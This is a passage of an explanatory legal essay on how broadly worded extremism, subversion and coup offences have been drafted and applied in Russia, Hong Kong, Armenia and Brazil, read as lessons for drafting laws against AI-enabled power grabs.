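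The first measure, a warning, can disrupt an organisation even though it carries no fine. In Novorossiysk, one of the activists resigned as head of her organisation to satisfy the prosecutor's demands. The prosecutor's office also applied to dissolve the organisation, citing further unlawful activity after the warnings, but withdrew the application because the office had not followed the correct procedure. A Circassian organisation received its second caution after it published a letter thanking Georgia's parliament for recognising a genocide of Circassians in the Russian Empire.

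If an organisation's leader calls for extremist activity without making clear that this is a personal view, the organisation must publicly disown the statement within five days. Failure to do so may count as a sign of extremism.

### The Venice Commission's opinion

In its *Opinion on the Federal Law on Combating Extremist Activity* (2012), the Venice Commission accepted that Russia faced real threats. It first criticized the law's list of extremist activities as a "very diverse array of actions" with no common characteristic. It found that other Russian laws defined some of these activities well enough, but several were too broad or unclear, and not all involved violence.

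The Commission wanted the item on stirring up discord to require violence expressly. It thought the item on religious superiority could make almost any missionary work extremist, because most religions teach that their own account of the world is the best. The definitions of extremist organisations and materials were also too broad, because they depended on the definition of extremist activity.

The Venice Commission also said that the warnings, liquidations and closures of media outlets endangered freedom of association and expression and needed amendment. In its opinion on Russia's security service, the FSB, the Commission examined similar warnings to individuals. It acknowledged that people could appeal, but said the warnings fell in a "grey zone" between legal and illegal conduct, where officials could use them arbitrarily and frighten people out of exercising their rights.

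The *Karastelev* judgment supports this concern about warnings. The European Court of Human Rights found that prosecutors had unfettered discretion, with no clear criteria for telling lawful conduct from conduct that merited a warning or a prosecution. The activist could appeal to a judge, but she complained that the judge relied on a report that the prosecutor's office had obtained and she had no chance to contest at trial. A year later, in *RID Novaya Gazeta and ZAO Novaya Gazeta v. Russia* (2021), the court found a violation where officials had cautioned a newspaper for an article that quoted a nationalist group's manifesto.

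Russian officials replied that the wording was safe in practice. They cited Supreme Court guidelines, officials' good faith and the interpretation a government legal institute gave in its comments on the law. The Commission found these assurances insufficient.

Russia's Constitutional Court made a better argument in 2013, when it held that a law can use broad terms if courts give them a settled meaning. Judges had to consider context, audience and whether there was a real threat to public order, and nobody could be restricted merely for departing from common beliefs. Courts can narrow a vague law this way, and many legal systems rely on them to do so. Much of the evidence on whether Russian courts did so had already come from the Jehovah's Witnesses.

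### A peaceful church in Taganrog

In January 2007 a deputy prosecutor general told regional prosecutors that Jehovah's Witnesses were a public threat, but conceded that such groups did not formally break Russian law. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022), prosecutors in the southern city of Taganrog warned the local congregation in October 2007 and applied in June 2008 to have it liquidated. A regional court declared it extremist in September 2009.

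Experts had examined 68 of the church's publications and found "indicators of inciting religious discord" in 34. The court also heard from two Orthodox priests and five believers who felt offended. The texts presented other churches as false and urged readers to leave them, but the court identified no call for violence.

In April 2017 Russia's Supreme Court liquidated the Jehovah's Witnesses' national organisation, which served about 400 congregations and 175,000 believers. By September 2021 prosecutors had charged 559 Witnesses, courts had convicted 133, and police had searched more than 1,547 homes. Dennis Christensen, a Danish believer, was sentenced to six years in prison. The trial court said he remained free to worship individually, but it treated opening the building, assigning speakers and arranging the cleaning as continuing a banned organisation's activities. He denied ever having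 been a member of the organisation. The appeal court rejected his argument that he had no extremist motive, saying that organising a banned association showed religious hatred "in itself".

The Strasbourg court ruled for the believers in June 2022. It held that the definition of extremism, as written and as applied, was too broad for people to foresee what it covered. Russian judges had not corrected this, so judicial review had failed as a safeguard. The court also found that the authorities had acted in bad faith, and told Russia to drop the pending cases and release the prisoners. Its standard was slightly looser than the Venice Commission's, because it allows a state to punish incitement to hatred even without a call for violence, but there was no evidence of either in this case.

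Hours after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia's ban on Jehovah's Witnesses, Russian lawmakers voted to end the court's jurisdiction, according to The Moscow Times' *Europe’s Top Rights Court Rules Against Russia’s Jehovah’s Witnesses Ban* (2022). In October 2021, Russia's Supreme Court had told judges that worship after a ban was not in itself a crime, as long as it contained no "indicators of extremism". That condition brought back the vague term that had caused the problem.

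### Navalny's organisations

Alexei Navalny was Russia's best-known opposition politician. He was already in prison when Moscow prosecutors asked a court on 16 April 2021 to ban his Anti-Corruption Foundation, his network of regional offices, and a sister foundation that defended protesters. They alleged that the groups used liberal slogans as cover for destabilising the country and changing the constitutional order. On 26 April the prosecutor suspended the regional offices on his own authority, and the network soon disbanded. The court heard the case behind closed doors, with much of the file classified, and granted the ban on 9 June. An appeal failed on 4 August, six weeks before a parliamentary election.

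Parliament had prepared for the ban. On 4 June President Vladimir Putin signed a law that stopped people connected with an extremist organisation from standing for election:

| | Founders and leaders | Members, staff and others involved |
|---|---|---|
| How long the bar lasts after the ban takes effect | Five years | Three years |
| How far back the connection can lie | Three years before the ban | One year before the ban |

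"Involvement" could include giving money or supporting the organisation online. Someone who left a regional office in the autumn of 2020 lost the right to stand until 2024, even though working there had been legal and neither the ban nor the election law existed yet. Officials also used the law against people outside Navalny's staff, keeping Lev Shlosberg, a regional politician from the liberal party Yabloko, off the ballot for alleged involvement.

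Criminal cases followed. Lilia Chanysheva ran the network's office in Ufa until the network disbanded, which was before the court banned it. Prosecutors charged her with organising an "extremist community", an offence that requires no earlier ban. She got seven and a half years in prison in 2023. An appeal court raised this to nine and a half, and a prisoner exchange freed her in August 2024. Navalny got 19 years in August 2023, partly on a similar charge, and died in prison in February 2024. Prosecutors have also charged dozens of people for donating to his foundation, often small sums.

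In January 2025 a court sentenced three of Navalny's lawyers, Vadim Kobzev, Alexei Liptser and Igor Sergunin, to between three and a half and five and a half years in prison. It treated passing messages between Navalny and his colleagues as participation in an extremist organisation. This weakens judicial review, since the next defendant will have more trouble finding a lawyer.

These cases, like Christensen's, involve liability by association. Once a court finds an organisation extremist, its employees, donors and lawyers can face penalties, though most of them had no part in the original case. The Taganrog congregation asked the court to add the national church organisation and two publishers to the case, but the court refused. A defendant in a later trial can dispute his link to the organisation, but it is usually too late to dispute whether the organisation was extremist.

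Bans on texts work in a similar way. According to Forum 18, which monitors religious freedom, even a very low-level court can declare a text extremist, and the ban then applies nationwide. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kashapov and Others v. Russia* (2025) involved two people who saved links to a video criticising the ruling party in 2011. A court in Novosibirsk banned the video in 2013 without hearing the other side, and the two were later fined 1,000 roubles each. Konstantin Zharinov received a two-year sentence for reposting a Ukrainian group's manifesto, which he had done eight months before Russia banned the group. A schoolteacher whose poem about Crimea was banned lost his job and had his bank accounts frozen.

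### Who the law reached

For the law's first decade, most of its misuse was against religious groups, which suggests that the government did not write it to remove Navalny. *Inappropriate Enforcement of Anti-Extremist Legislation in Russia in 2012* did not find the sharp rise in political cases that SOVA Center, its publisher, had expected after the protests of the previous winter. Unjustified convictions for non-violent offences increased significantly, but almost all came from cases opened before the December 2011 election, and very few of the people convicted had joined the protests.

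The political targets were mainly groups that officials or the public saw as radical: the far left, militant anti-fascists, nationalists and LGBT activists. SOVA Center blamed police who wanted better statistics, as well as overly broad ideas about protecting religious and ethnic tolerance.

This qualifies the argument from abuse, because at first the usual victims were not an incumbent's rivals, and much of the harm came from ordinary officials trying to raise their case numbers. But by 2021 prosecutors had a broad definition of extremism, a tested procedure and years of favourable rulings, mostly against people with few defenders. They therefore needed little new law to ban the main opposition network.

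### The law in 2025 and 2026

Parliament has kept adding to the law. SOVA Center's *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* (2026) describes two changes from July 2025. A group that a criminal court finds to be an "extremist community" now goes on the official list of extremist organisations without a separate ban case, so anyone who continues its activities risks prosecution. People who knowingly search for extremist materials online face a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, which SOVA Center calls unprecedented even by Soviet standards. SOVA Center knew of only one person charged with this by the end of 2025.

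In November 2025 the Supreme Court declared Navalny's foundation, by then based abroad, a terrorist organisation, which exposes its supporters to heavier penalties. The following month it revised its guidance on extremist crimes. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that, under the revised guidance, criticising public figures over their official duties is not incitement to hatred. But SOVA Center compared the old and new texts and found that the court had removed a protection under which criticism of politicians did not in itself count as humiliating their dignity.

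The Strasbourg court still rules on Russian cases that predate September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the convention. In May 2025 it decided 31 applications together in *Kashapov*, relying mainly on *Taganrog*, and awarded most applicants between €7,500 and €10,000. Some had waited more than 15 years, and Russia no longer carries out such judgments.

Governments with better reasons for using the concept of extremism also adopt it. Moldova's pro-European government, facing vote-buying and foreign interference, widened its definition of extremist activity less than four months before the September 2025 election. In its *Opinion on Law no. 100/2025 containing a set of legislative amendments* (2026), the Venice Commission accepted that the threat was serious but asked for much the same changes as for Russia's law: a clear requirement of intent, and a high threshold tied to incitement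 to violence or "comparable forms of concrete harm". The human rights office of the OSCE, a security organisation that includes Russia and the United States, went further in an opinion on another extremism law from 2003, questioning whether a state should keep a special law on "extremist activity" at all because the term is so hard to define.

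## Subversion without force in Hong Kong

A prosecutor has to prove more to convict someone of subversion than an official does to add a name to a register. Hong Kong's courts have still convicted 45 opposition politicians and activists of conspiring to commit subversion, because they planned to win a majority in the legislature and then vote down the government's budget. None of them was charged with planning to use force.

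### The words of Article 22

Beijing imposed the National Security Law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, after a year of protests and unrest. Article 22 of the law makes subversion a crime. In the official English translation, the Hong Kong Government's *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), the offence has three elements:

- Means: the accused must use "force or threat of force or other unlawful means".
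- Act: the accused must organise, plan, commit or take part in one of four acts. These are overthrowing or undermining China's basic system, overthrowing the central or Hong Kong authorities, attacking government premises so that the authorities can't work normally, and "seriously interfering in, disrupting, or undermining" the lawful work of a "body of power". Prosecutors used the last of these against the 47.
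- Intent: the accused must act "with a view to subverting the State power".

A principal offender faces between ten years and life in prison, an active participant three to ten years, and anyone else up to three.

Most of the case depended on the meaning of the words "other unlawful means". Lawyers use "unlawful" for much more than crime. For example, a minister acts unlawfully if she grants a licence without consulting the people she is required to consult. A court may cancel the licence, but she would not go to prison for it.

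### A plan to refuse every budget

The Basic Law, Hong Kong's mini-constitution, gives the Legislative Council a way to bring down the chief executive, who heads the government. Under Articles 50 to 52, which China Daily's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2016) reproduces, it works like this:

1. The council refuses to pass the budget. If consultations don't produce a consensus, the chief executive may dissolve the council, but only once in each term of office.
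2. The chief executive may ask the council for provisional funds. If the council has already been dissolved, she may approve short-term spending herself, at the previous year's level, until the election.
3. If the new council also refuses to pass the original budget, the chief executive must resign.

In July 2020 the pro-democracy camp held an unofficial primary to choose its candidates for the coming council election. It called the plan "35+", after the number of seats it needed for a majority in the 70-member council. Most candidates signed an online declaration, "Resolute Resistance, Inked Without Regret". HKFP (2024), a Hong Kong news site, reports that 33 of the eventual defendants promised in the declaration to use legislators' powers, including the budget veto, to make the chief executive respond to the five demands of the 2019 protests. Those demands included dropping the charges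 against protesters and holding people accountable for alleged police brutality.

The government later postponed the election, citing the pandemic, so no council elected under the plan voted on a budget. Prosecutors therefore charged conspiracy, meaning an agreement to commit the offence. Under Hong Kong law, people can be guilty of conspiracy even if their plan could not have succeeded.

The organisers had agreed on the plan before the National Security Law existed. Prosecutors said the agreement became unlawful when the law took effect and that the defendants carried on with it. The trial court held that the law was not retrospective, and it did not accept that the plan had necessarily been criminal before July. But it allowed the prosecution to use earlier statements as evidence of what defendants were thinking. In Verfassungsblog's *The “Hong Kong 47” Verdict* (2024), the legal commentator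 Lo Pui-yin concludes that the defendants would not have been prosecuted on this charge if they had stopped after 30 June, for instance by heeding Beijing's warnings that their plan might be subversive. They had less than two weeks between that date and the primary to work out what a new and untested offence covered.

Police arrested the defendants in January 2021, and most were in custody from 28 February until the verdict more than three years later. Of the 47 people charged, 31 pleaded guilty, and four of those testified for the prosecution. The other 16 stood trial for 118 days before three judges from a list that the chief executive draws up for national security cases. On 30 May 2024 the judges convicted 14 and acquitted two.

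### Unlawful but not criminal

The defence relied on *ejusdem generis*, an old rule of interpretation under which general words that follow specific ones cover only things of the same kind. For example, a sign that bans "cars, vans and other vehicles" probably doesn't ban prams. The defence argued that "other unlawful means" therefore had to involve force or the threat of it, because the law names those means just before that phrase. It also argued that, even if force wasn't required, the means had to be criminal.

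The judges called it "absurd and illogical" to limit the offence to force and held that requiring a crime would defeat the law's purpose, according to Bernacchi Chambers' *HKSAR v Ng Gordon Ching Hang (吳政亨) & Ors*, a law-report summary of the verdict. They found the unlawful means in breaches of two other articles of the Basic Law. Article 73 gives the council the power to examine and approve budgets, which the judges read as a duty to consider each budget on its merits. Article 104 requires legislators to swear to uphold the Basic Law. Under their reading, the council could reject a budget, but a majority that decided beforehand to refuse every budget would breach both articles.

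The text gives the first defence argument some support. Article 20 of the same law punishes secession "whether or not by force or threat of force". The drafters therefore knew how to make force irrelevant, and they chose different words for subversion. But if the other means also had to involve force, mentioning them would add very little.

The second argument is stronger, because even if the court accepted it, those words would still cover crimes that need no force, such as bribery, forgery and hacking. The judges relied in their answer on the law's purpose of preventing and punishing threats to national security, but a court can justify almost any extension of a security offence that way.

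Their reading also allowed a breach of Article 73 to form part of an offence that carries life imprisonment. A legislator who votes for a bad reason would normally answer to voters, or perhaps to a court that could rule on whether the vote was valid.

### Is a budget veto serious interference?

The defence pointed out that the Basic Law lets the chief executive ask for provisional funds if legislators refuse the budget. The judges replied that legislators determined to refuse every budget would refuse those funds too. After a dissolution, the chief executive could keep spending at the old level without the council but could not pay for new policies or increases, and the judges considered this serious enough for subversion.

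Other legislatures cause comparable disruption without anyone calling it subversion. Lo notes that parts of the US federal government sometimes shut down because Congress has not approved funding in time. Legal scholars Albert Chen and Zhu Guobin observed that the clause on serious interference was introduced to deter acts such as the 2019 invasion of the council's building. Chen questioned whether the clause could apply to the 47.

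Lo thinks the prosecution's case makes sense only given Beijing's long-standing position that Hong Kong has an "executive-led" system. On that view, the council checks the chief executive but may not set out to overthrow her, and the clause protects her from a determined majority. There is a real constitutional argument for this, since a hostile council could block the entire programme of a chief executive who has no party or guaranteed majority. But Articles 50 and 52 already deal with that situation, and they may require the chief executive to resign.

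### Intent without knowledge of the law

The requirement of an intent to subvert could have protected people who thought they were using the Basic Law as written, but the trial court interpreted the requirement in a way that removed most of this protection.

First, the judges held that a person who intends to cause serious interference with the government's work thereby acts "with a view to subverting the State power". They said the article could be "self-defining". Prosecutors must prove the act and the intention to cause its consequences, but they don't need to prove any further aim, such as replacing the system of government.

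Second, a defendant didn't need to know that the means were unlawful. Some defendants testified that they had believed the plan complied with the new law, but the judges ruled that such a mistake was irrelevant. Criminal courts often refuse to excuse ignorance of the law, with good reason, because excusing it would reward people for not finding out what the law is. But the rule is harsher when the unlawfulness comes from a duty that a court first spells out at the defendant's own trial. The judges said the limits of the offence were "clear and certain", though a lawyer advising a candidate in early July 2020 would have found it hard to say the same.

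The court still required proof against each defendant. The judges acquitted Lawrence Lau, a barrister who had never advocated vetoing the budget in his campaign. They also acquitted Lee Yue-shun, who had joined his party's campaign late and missed the meeting where his party leader allegedly promised the veto. Nobody could prove that he had taken part in his party's endorsement of the declaration. These were the first acquittals under the National Security Law, and the Court of Appeal later upheld Lau's. The judges cleared both men because the evidence did not tie them to the plan, so the acquittals do not make the plan any safer for others.

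### Sentences

In November 2024 the court sentenced the 45 convicted people to prison terms ranging from four years and two months to ten years, according to 香港中通社's *香港“35+顛覆案”11人申終極上訴許可 下周頒布決定* (2026). The legal scholar Benny Tai, whom the court considered the mastermind, received the longest term, Lin reports in *Hong Kong Court of Appeal to hear arguments*.

Most defendants played smaller roles. Ng Kin-wai, a former district councillor, was sentenced to five years and seven months in prison as an active participant. Prosecutors cited his talk of "toppling the regime" at a primary election forum after the law took effect. He was 25 when he went into custody and 31 when he left prison in September 2026, according to 法庭線 The Witness' *47人案｜伍健偉中秋出獄 陳情稱五大訴求合情理 確認無悔、選擇留港齊上齊落* (2026).

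### The Court of Appeal

Twelve defendants appealed against conviction or sentence, and the Court of Appeal dismissed every appeal on 23 February 2026. It agreed that Article 22 covers all unlawful means, criminal or not, according to RTHK's *Court rejects appeals of 12 convicted of subversion* (2026).

The appeal judges put more weight than the trial court on the constitutional order as a whole. The Hong Kong Government's *Court of Appeal delivers judgement on appeals of conspiracy to commit subversion* reports their view that the Basic Law sets up an executive-led system, that the council must use its powers within it, and that the core of its budget power is to examine a budget's merits on fiscal grounds. Tai had publicised the plan as a "constitutional mass destruction weapon" that would force the chief executive out, paralyse the government and make Beijing declare an end to "one country,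 two systems", the arrangement that gives Hong Kong its autonomy. The judges held that anyone who joined knew this, and that a legislator who pursued that aim under the pretext of examining budgets would break the oath.

They called any plan to veto budgets regardless of content "clearly an abuse of the power" of legislators, as Internazionale's *Hong Kong appeals court upholds jailing of 12 activists* (2026) reports. This makes a vote's lawfulness depend on the reason for it. By this reasoning, if one legislator rejects a budget because it spends too little on housing and another rejects it because he wants a new chief executive, only the second has abused his power.

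The appeal judges treated intent similarly. According to JURIST's *Hong Kong apex court to hear subversion convictions appeals*, they held that intending to trigger the resignation mechanism in Article 52 of the Basic Law was itself the intent that the crime requires. They therefore treated a plan to use a procedure in the Basic Law as evidence of intent to subvert the order it created.

The court also said that ignorance of the law could not reduce a sentence in this case, and called the trial court's discounts on that ground "entirely gratuitous".

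### The government's case

The Hong Kong government denies that it prosecuted people for holding a primary. Lo agrees on this point, saying that the primary was one step in the plan and that the crime lay in what the candidates agreed to do after winning.

The government also says the plan went well beyond action in the council. Under the "10 Steps to mutual destruction", revealed at the trial, large-scale street riots would help bring Hong Kong to a standstill while other countries imposed political and economic sanctions. The government says ordinary residents would have suffered, and the trial court found that the consequences would have been as serious as overthrowing the government. The government adds that the courts decide cases on evidence, whatever the defendants' politics, and the two acquittals are some evidence of that.

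The unlawful means that prosecutors listed in the charge were a scheme to abuse legislators' powers, standing or not standing for election, agreeing to vote a certain way, and wilfully failing in a legislator's duties. Riots were not among them. The talk of riots made the plan look more dangerous and helped to show its purpose, and a government has good reason to worry about a group that wants riots, sanctions and a paralysed budget at the same time. If prosecutors could have proved that each defendant agreed to riots, they could presumably have relied on "force or threat of force", and the argument over other means would have mattered much less.

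The chief executive chairs the Committee for Safeguarding National Security, which must consent to the appointment of the prosecutors who bring these cases, and no court may review the committee's decisions. So the person the 47 hoped to force from office led the body that had to approve their prosecutors. This does not prove that she directed the case, but it closely matches the argument from abuse, in which the incumbent controls the first judgement and the accused are rivals.

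### Five questions for the top court

On 10 August 2026 the Court of Appeal certified that the case raised five questions of "great and general importance". RTHK's *11 granted leave to appeal in subversion case* (2026) lists them:

1. What does "other unlawful means" in Article 22 mean?
2. Is it confined to acts by force or threat of force?
3. Is it confined to criminal acts?
4. Does the principle of non-intervention apply? (Under this principle, courts generally stay out of the legislature's internal business.)
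5. Would an accused person have the specific intent to subvert in the circumstances of this case?

Even with the certificate, the Court of Final Appeal must still decide whether to take the case. Eleven defendants have asked it to, and it has scheduled a hearing on their request for 10 December 2026, according to 法庭線 The Witness' *47人案｜11被告申請終極上訴許可 終院排期12.10聆訊* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, it had not decided any of the five questions.

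The answer to the third question could matter most, but even a favourable one might not free the defendants. Late in the trial, prosecutors argued that even before the National Security Law, the plan had been a conspiracy to commit misconduct in public office, which is an ordinary crime. The trial judges refused to let them use the argument to bring in earlier statements, partly because it came after the accomplice witnesses had finished testifying. Prosecutors could try a similar argument again if the top court ruled that subversion must involve a crime. The court's reading of the law would also not be final. JURIST notes that Article 65 gives the Standing Committee of China's national legislature the power to interpret the law.

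A ruling would come too late to spare many defendants prison. Eighteen of the 45 had already served their sentences by February 2026.

### From votes to slogans

Hong Kong prosecutors have also used the related offence of inciting subversion, which carries up to ten years in prison. On 21 August 2026 a court convicted Lee Cheuk-yan and Chow Hang-tung, two former leaders of the Hong Kong Alliance, a group known for its candlelit vigils for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Both had pleaded not guilty, while a third leader, Albert Ho, had pleaded guilty.

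According to *「結束一黨專政」成定罪關鍵 李卓人、鄒幸彤煽動顛覆罪成恐判10年* (劉, 2026), the decisive evidence was the group's long use of the slogan "end one-party rule", rather than the vigils alone. The judges thought the slogan was meant to make the public lose confidence in the Communist Party and so weaken the political system. Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, said the group had deliberately spread hatred of the party and encouraged people to subvert state power (Chen, 2026, *‘Hong Kong Alliance’ found guilty of inciting subversion*). Lee Cheuk-yan was sentenced to seven years in prison and Chow to seven years and three months. Chow appealed on 5 October (法庭線 The Witness, 2026, *支聯會案 鄒幸彤提定罪及判刑上訴 被裁煽顛罪成判囚7年3個月*).

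Lo suggested in 2024 that the reading of "unlawful means" in the case of the 47 need not worry residents in general, because it rested on duties that only public officeholders have. The Alliance verdict makes that less reassuring, and so does the case of the 47 itself. None of the candidates had yet won a seat in the election they were planning for, and Gordon Ng, who was not a candidate in the primary, was convicted for joining an agreement about how other people would vote.

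### An open list of means

Article 22 covers subversion by force, by the threat of force and by "unlawful means". The first two are easy to recognise, but the third can include a breach of any legal duty, even one that nobody had treated as criminal before. The Hong Kong courts found such a duty in the article that gives legislators power over the budget. Once a breach of it counted as "unlawful means", the courts could treat the use of a constitutional power as an attack on the constitution.

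A legislature that wants to avoid this can define the offence with a closed list of means. Many European offences, for example, require violence. A list of specific crimes would cover more, including bribery and hacking, but it protects people only if those crimes are narrow, and misconduct in public office is too broad. An exclusion clause could also exempt standing for election, voting in a legislature and starting a constitutional procedure. The exemption would need to apply whatever the person's motive, because a court could otherwise decide that a legislator who votes for the wrong reason is not really exercising the power to vote.

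Closing the list could leave out some power grabs, which matters for AI rules and bills that use similar verbs. In Forethought's scenario of an executive coup, a head of state takes control largely through emergency powers and other official acts, and a requirement of force might exclude most of them. But an open list doesn't reliably cover him either, because Article 22 mainly protects the bodies that hold power from people who want to disrupt or overthrow them, and he would already be in charge of one.

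## Crimes of seizing power or overthrowing the constitutional order

Many countries make it a separate crime to seize power or overthrow the constitutional order. These offences are the closest existing model for a law against AI-enabled power grabs, because they can apply to a president as well as to rebels. Since 2018, prosecutors in Armenia, Bolivia, Brazil and South Korea have used these or similar offences against current or former heads of state.

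In every case except South Korea's, the accused had already lost power to political opponents when prosecutors brought charges. The law may have been working, since prosecutors rarely charge a leader who still controls the government, or the new incumbents may have been taking revenge.

### Armenia drops the requirement of violence

Armenia held a disputed presidential election in February 2008. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, clashes the following month killed at least eight people, including a police officer, and the outgoing president, Robert Kocharyan, declared emergency rule. Prosecutors then charged seven opposition figures under Article 300 of the Criminal Code with trying to usurp power. After criticism from the Council of Europe, parliament rewrote the offence in March 2009, and prosecutors dropped those charges.

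The rewriting produced a new Article 300.1, which *Decision of the Constitutional Court of the Republic of Armenia* (2021) quotes in full. The article set a prison term of 10 to 15 years for overthrowing the constitutional order. It defined the overthrow as the "actual elimination" of any norm in Articles 1 to 5, or the first part of Article 6, of the constitution, "expressed by termination of this norm in the legal system". These norms are broad principles, such as the separation of powers.

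The older offence had required violence. The new one did not mention it, so prosecutors could in theory charge someone who had overthrown the constitutional order just by signing a document. But without violence, the offence depended entirely on the phrase "actual elimination", which nobody could define with confidence. That makes the change less of an advantage in a law against power grabs than it might seem. For example, a president who postpones an election by a month has probably broken a constitutional norm, but it is much less clear that he has eliminated it.

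Parliament's representative made the problem worse when he defended the article in court. He said people could commit the crime by abolishing institutions or upsetting the balance of powers, but also by violating or restricting human rights. On that reading, a police chief who unlawfully banned a march might be guilty of overthrowing the state.

A protest movement brought Nikol Pashinyan to power in 2018. He had helped lead the 2008 protests and had gone to prison over them. Within three months of his coming to power, investigators charged Kocharyan under Article 300.1, alleging that he had unlawfully used the army against the protesters. They were applying a law from March 2009 to events of February and March 2008.

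### Defining a crime by pointing to a constitution

Kocharyan and the court trying him both asked the Constitutional Court to review the article. Before deciding, it sought advice from the European Court of Human Rights, which can give non-binding opinions to the highest courts of some member states. Only France had used this procedure before.

The Strasbourg court replied in May 2020 that a criminal law may, in principle, refer to another law for part of its meaning, even if the other law is a constitution. But the two laws, read together, must still meet the test of foreseeability. The court said the clearest method is to make the reference explicit and set out the elements of the crime in the criminal law itself. It added that the other law may not widen the crime as defined there.

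If a customs offence refers to a schedule of prohibited goods, an importer can look up the schedule to find out what the offence covers. But a constitution's opening articles contain principles rather than instructions, so a reader who looks them up may learn nothing more about what the crime covers.

The Armenian judges also asked how to compare an old offence with a newer one. The Strasbourg court told them to look at what the defendant allegedly did, rather than compare the two definitions in the abstract. They may not apply the later law if it is harsher for that defendant. If the evidence showed that Kocharyan had used violence to overthrow the constitutional order, he could have been guilty under the old article too, and the new one, which carried the same penalty, might not have made his position worse. Without violence, the old article would not have covered him, so the new one could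 not be applied to him.

The Venice Commission's *Amicus curiae brief relating to Article 300.1 of the Criminal Code* (2020), written for the Constitutional Court, compares how states define such crimes, based on replies from the Commission's members. The Commission called its conclusions tentative because the replies varied so much in detail. Most states do not define "constitutional order" in their statutes. Their offences of treason, insurrection or rebellion usually require violence, force or a threat, and an intent to direct it against the constitutional order or something closely related. Where a state does not require violence or this intent, the law generally names more specific acts, such as distributing the writings of an unconstitutional party.

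Armenia's article had neither safeguard. The Commission also found no other state whose statute defined the crime by citing numbered articles of the constitution, though many referred to constitutional principles or institutions.

The Commission could not identify a best practice because there was almost no case law, and most states reported never having applied these offences. It suggested that the common practice of leaving the terms undefined might answer some criticism of their vagueness. This is weak reassurance, because most of these laws are untested. More usefully, the Commission advised that the more broadly a legislature words such an offence, the more weight judges should give to the rights of the accused, reading the offence narrowly and resolving doubts in the accused's favour.

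### Why Armenia's court struck the article down

The Constitutional Court declared Article 300.1 void on 26 March 2021, for several reasons.

Armenia had substantially revised its constitution in 2015, but parliament had never updated the criminal article's references to it. The trial court could not tell whether to use the 2005 or the 2015 version, and a citizen could not reasonably be expected to know either.

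The definition also contradicted itself. The Constitutional Court reasoned that a norm ceases to exist in law through a formal procedure, such as when parliament repeals it or a court annuls it. But the article referred to eliminating a norm *in fact*, and ignoring a constitutional rule does not repeal it. Armenian law also did not define the "legal system" in which the norm had to cease to exist, and the trial court did not know whether a temporary or isolated breach would be enough.

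The judges found the wording so vague that it invited arbitrary use and let officials expand the crime. The vagueness also made the article disproportionate. Parliament was entitled to protect the constitutional order, but it had not explained why it chose these particular norms, and an offence nobody could understand was not a suitable way to protect them.

The contradiction would be hard to remove by editing. People who seize power often leave the constitution's text unchanged and stop obeying it. If the crime requires formal repeal, it does not cover them. If it requires only that a norm has stopped working in practice, a prosecutor can allege this after any serious breach. A law can avoid both problems by defining the crime by what the person does, such as preventing a legislature from meeting, instead of by what has happened to the constitution.

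The trial court dropped the charge against Kocharyan in April 2021, and two months later an alliance he led came second in the parliamentary election. The review therefore worked in time for him to stand, although he had been in and out of custody since 2018. RFE/RL reported that his supporters had accused law enforcement agencies of pressuring judges, and that a judge who had suspended his trial and ordered his release faced apparently unrelated forgery charges. But the Constitutional Court ruled against the government's case even after Pashinyan's majority had replaced three of the court's members.

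### Brazil's 2021 law

Until 2021, Brazil had a National Security Law passed in 1983, in the last years of its military dictatorship. Police used it to investigate critics of President Jair Bolsonaro, including a YouTuber who had called him genocidal over his handling of the pandemic. The Supreme Court also relied on the law to order the arrest of a pro-Bolsonaro congressman who had threatened its judges.

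Congress replaced it with Law 14.197, which added a chapter on crimes against democratic institutions to the Penal Code. Two of its offences concern the seizure of power:

| | Violent abolition of the democratic rule of law | Coup d'état |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Trying to abolish the democratic rule of law by preventing or restricting the exercise of constitutional powers | Trying to depose the legitimately constituted government |
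| Required means | Violence or serious threat | Violence or serious threat |
| Prison term, before any penalty for the violence itself | 4 to 8 years | 4 to 12 years |

Both offences punish the attempt because nobody prosecutes a coup that has succeeded. The coup offence protects a government, while the other protects the exercise of constitutional powers, including those of courts and legislatures. An incumbent president can't easily depose his own government, but he can use soldiers to stop a court from working. The offence protecting constitutional powers therefore covers a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes powers that belong to other institutions.

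The chapter ends with a clause that excludes journalism and criticism of the constitutional powers from its crimes. It also excludes demands for rights made through marches, meetings, strikes, gatherings or any other form of political demonstration "with social purposes". That last phrase leaves some room for argument, since a judge has to decide which purposes are social. Even so, a defendant can cite the clause from the first day of an investigation. The candidates in Hong Kong had no such clause to cite when judges read "other unlawful means" to include a planned budget veto.

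Bolsonaro signed the law himself, in September 2021.

### The case against Bolsonaro

Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Prosecutors alleged that he and his allies then tried to keep him in power. They said he and the heads of the armed forces discussed a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result. The army and air force commanders refused to take part and later testified about it. Officers also drew up a plan to kill Lula, his vice-president-elect and the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

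In September 2025, a panel of five Supreme Court judges voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. His convictions included both offences in the table and leading an armed criminal organisation.

Bolsonaro never signed a decree, and he was in Florida during the riot. His lawyers argued that he had only considered measures that the constitution allows, and that thinking about a crime, or even preparing one, is not attempting it. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, largely agreed. The majority treated the meetings, the murder plan and the riot as parts of one scheme that had already gone beyond preparation. Although the law required violence, the court still had to decide how closely a leader must be connected to other people's violence.

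Other objections concerned the court. Moraes oversaw the investigation and judged the case, though he was allegedly one of the intended murder victims. Of the other judges on the panel, one had been Lula's personal lawyer and another his justice minister. The court refused to remove them. Fux thought the case belonged in a lower court because Bolsonaro no longer held office, or at least before all eleven Supreme Court judges. The Supreme Court had widened its jurisdiction over former officials only six months before the verdict. Because the case began there, Bolsonaro had no ordinary appeal to a higher court.

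These faults are serious, and a court with more distance from the case could have avoided some of them. But there was still evidence against Bolsonaro. Two of the most damaging witnesses were commanders who had served under him, and his former aide gave evidence in return for leniency.

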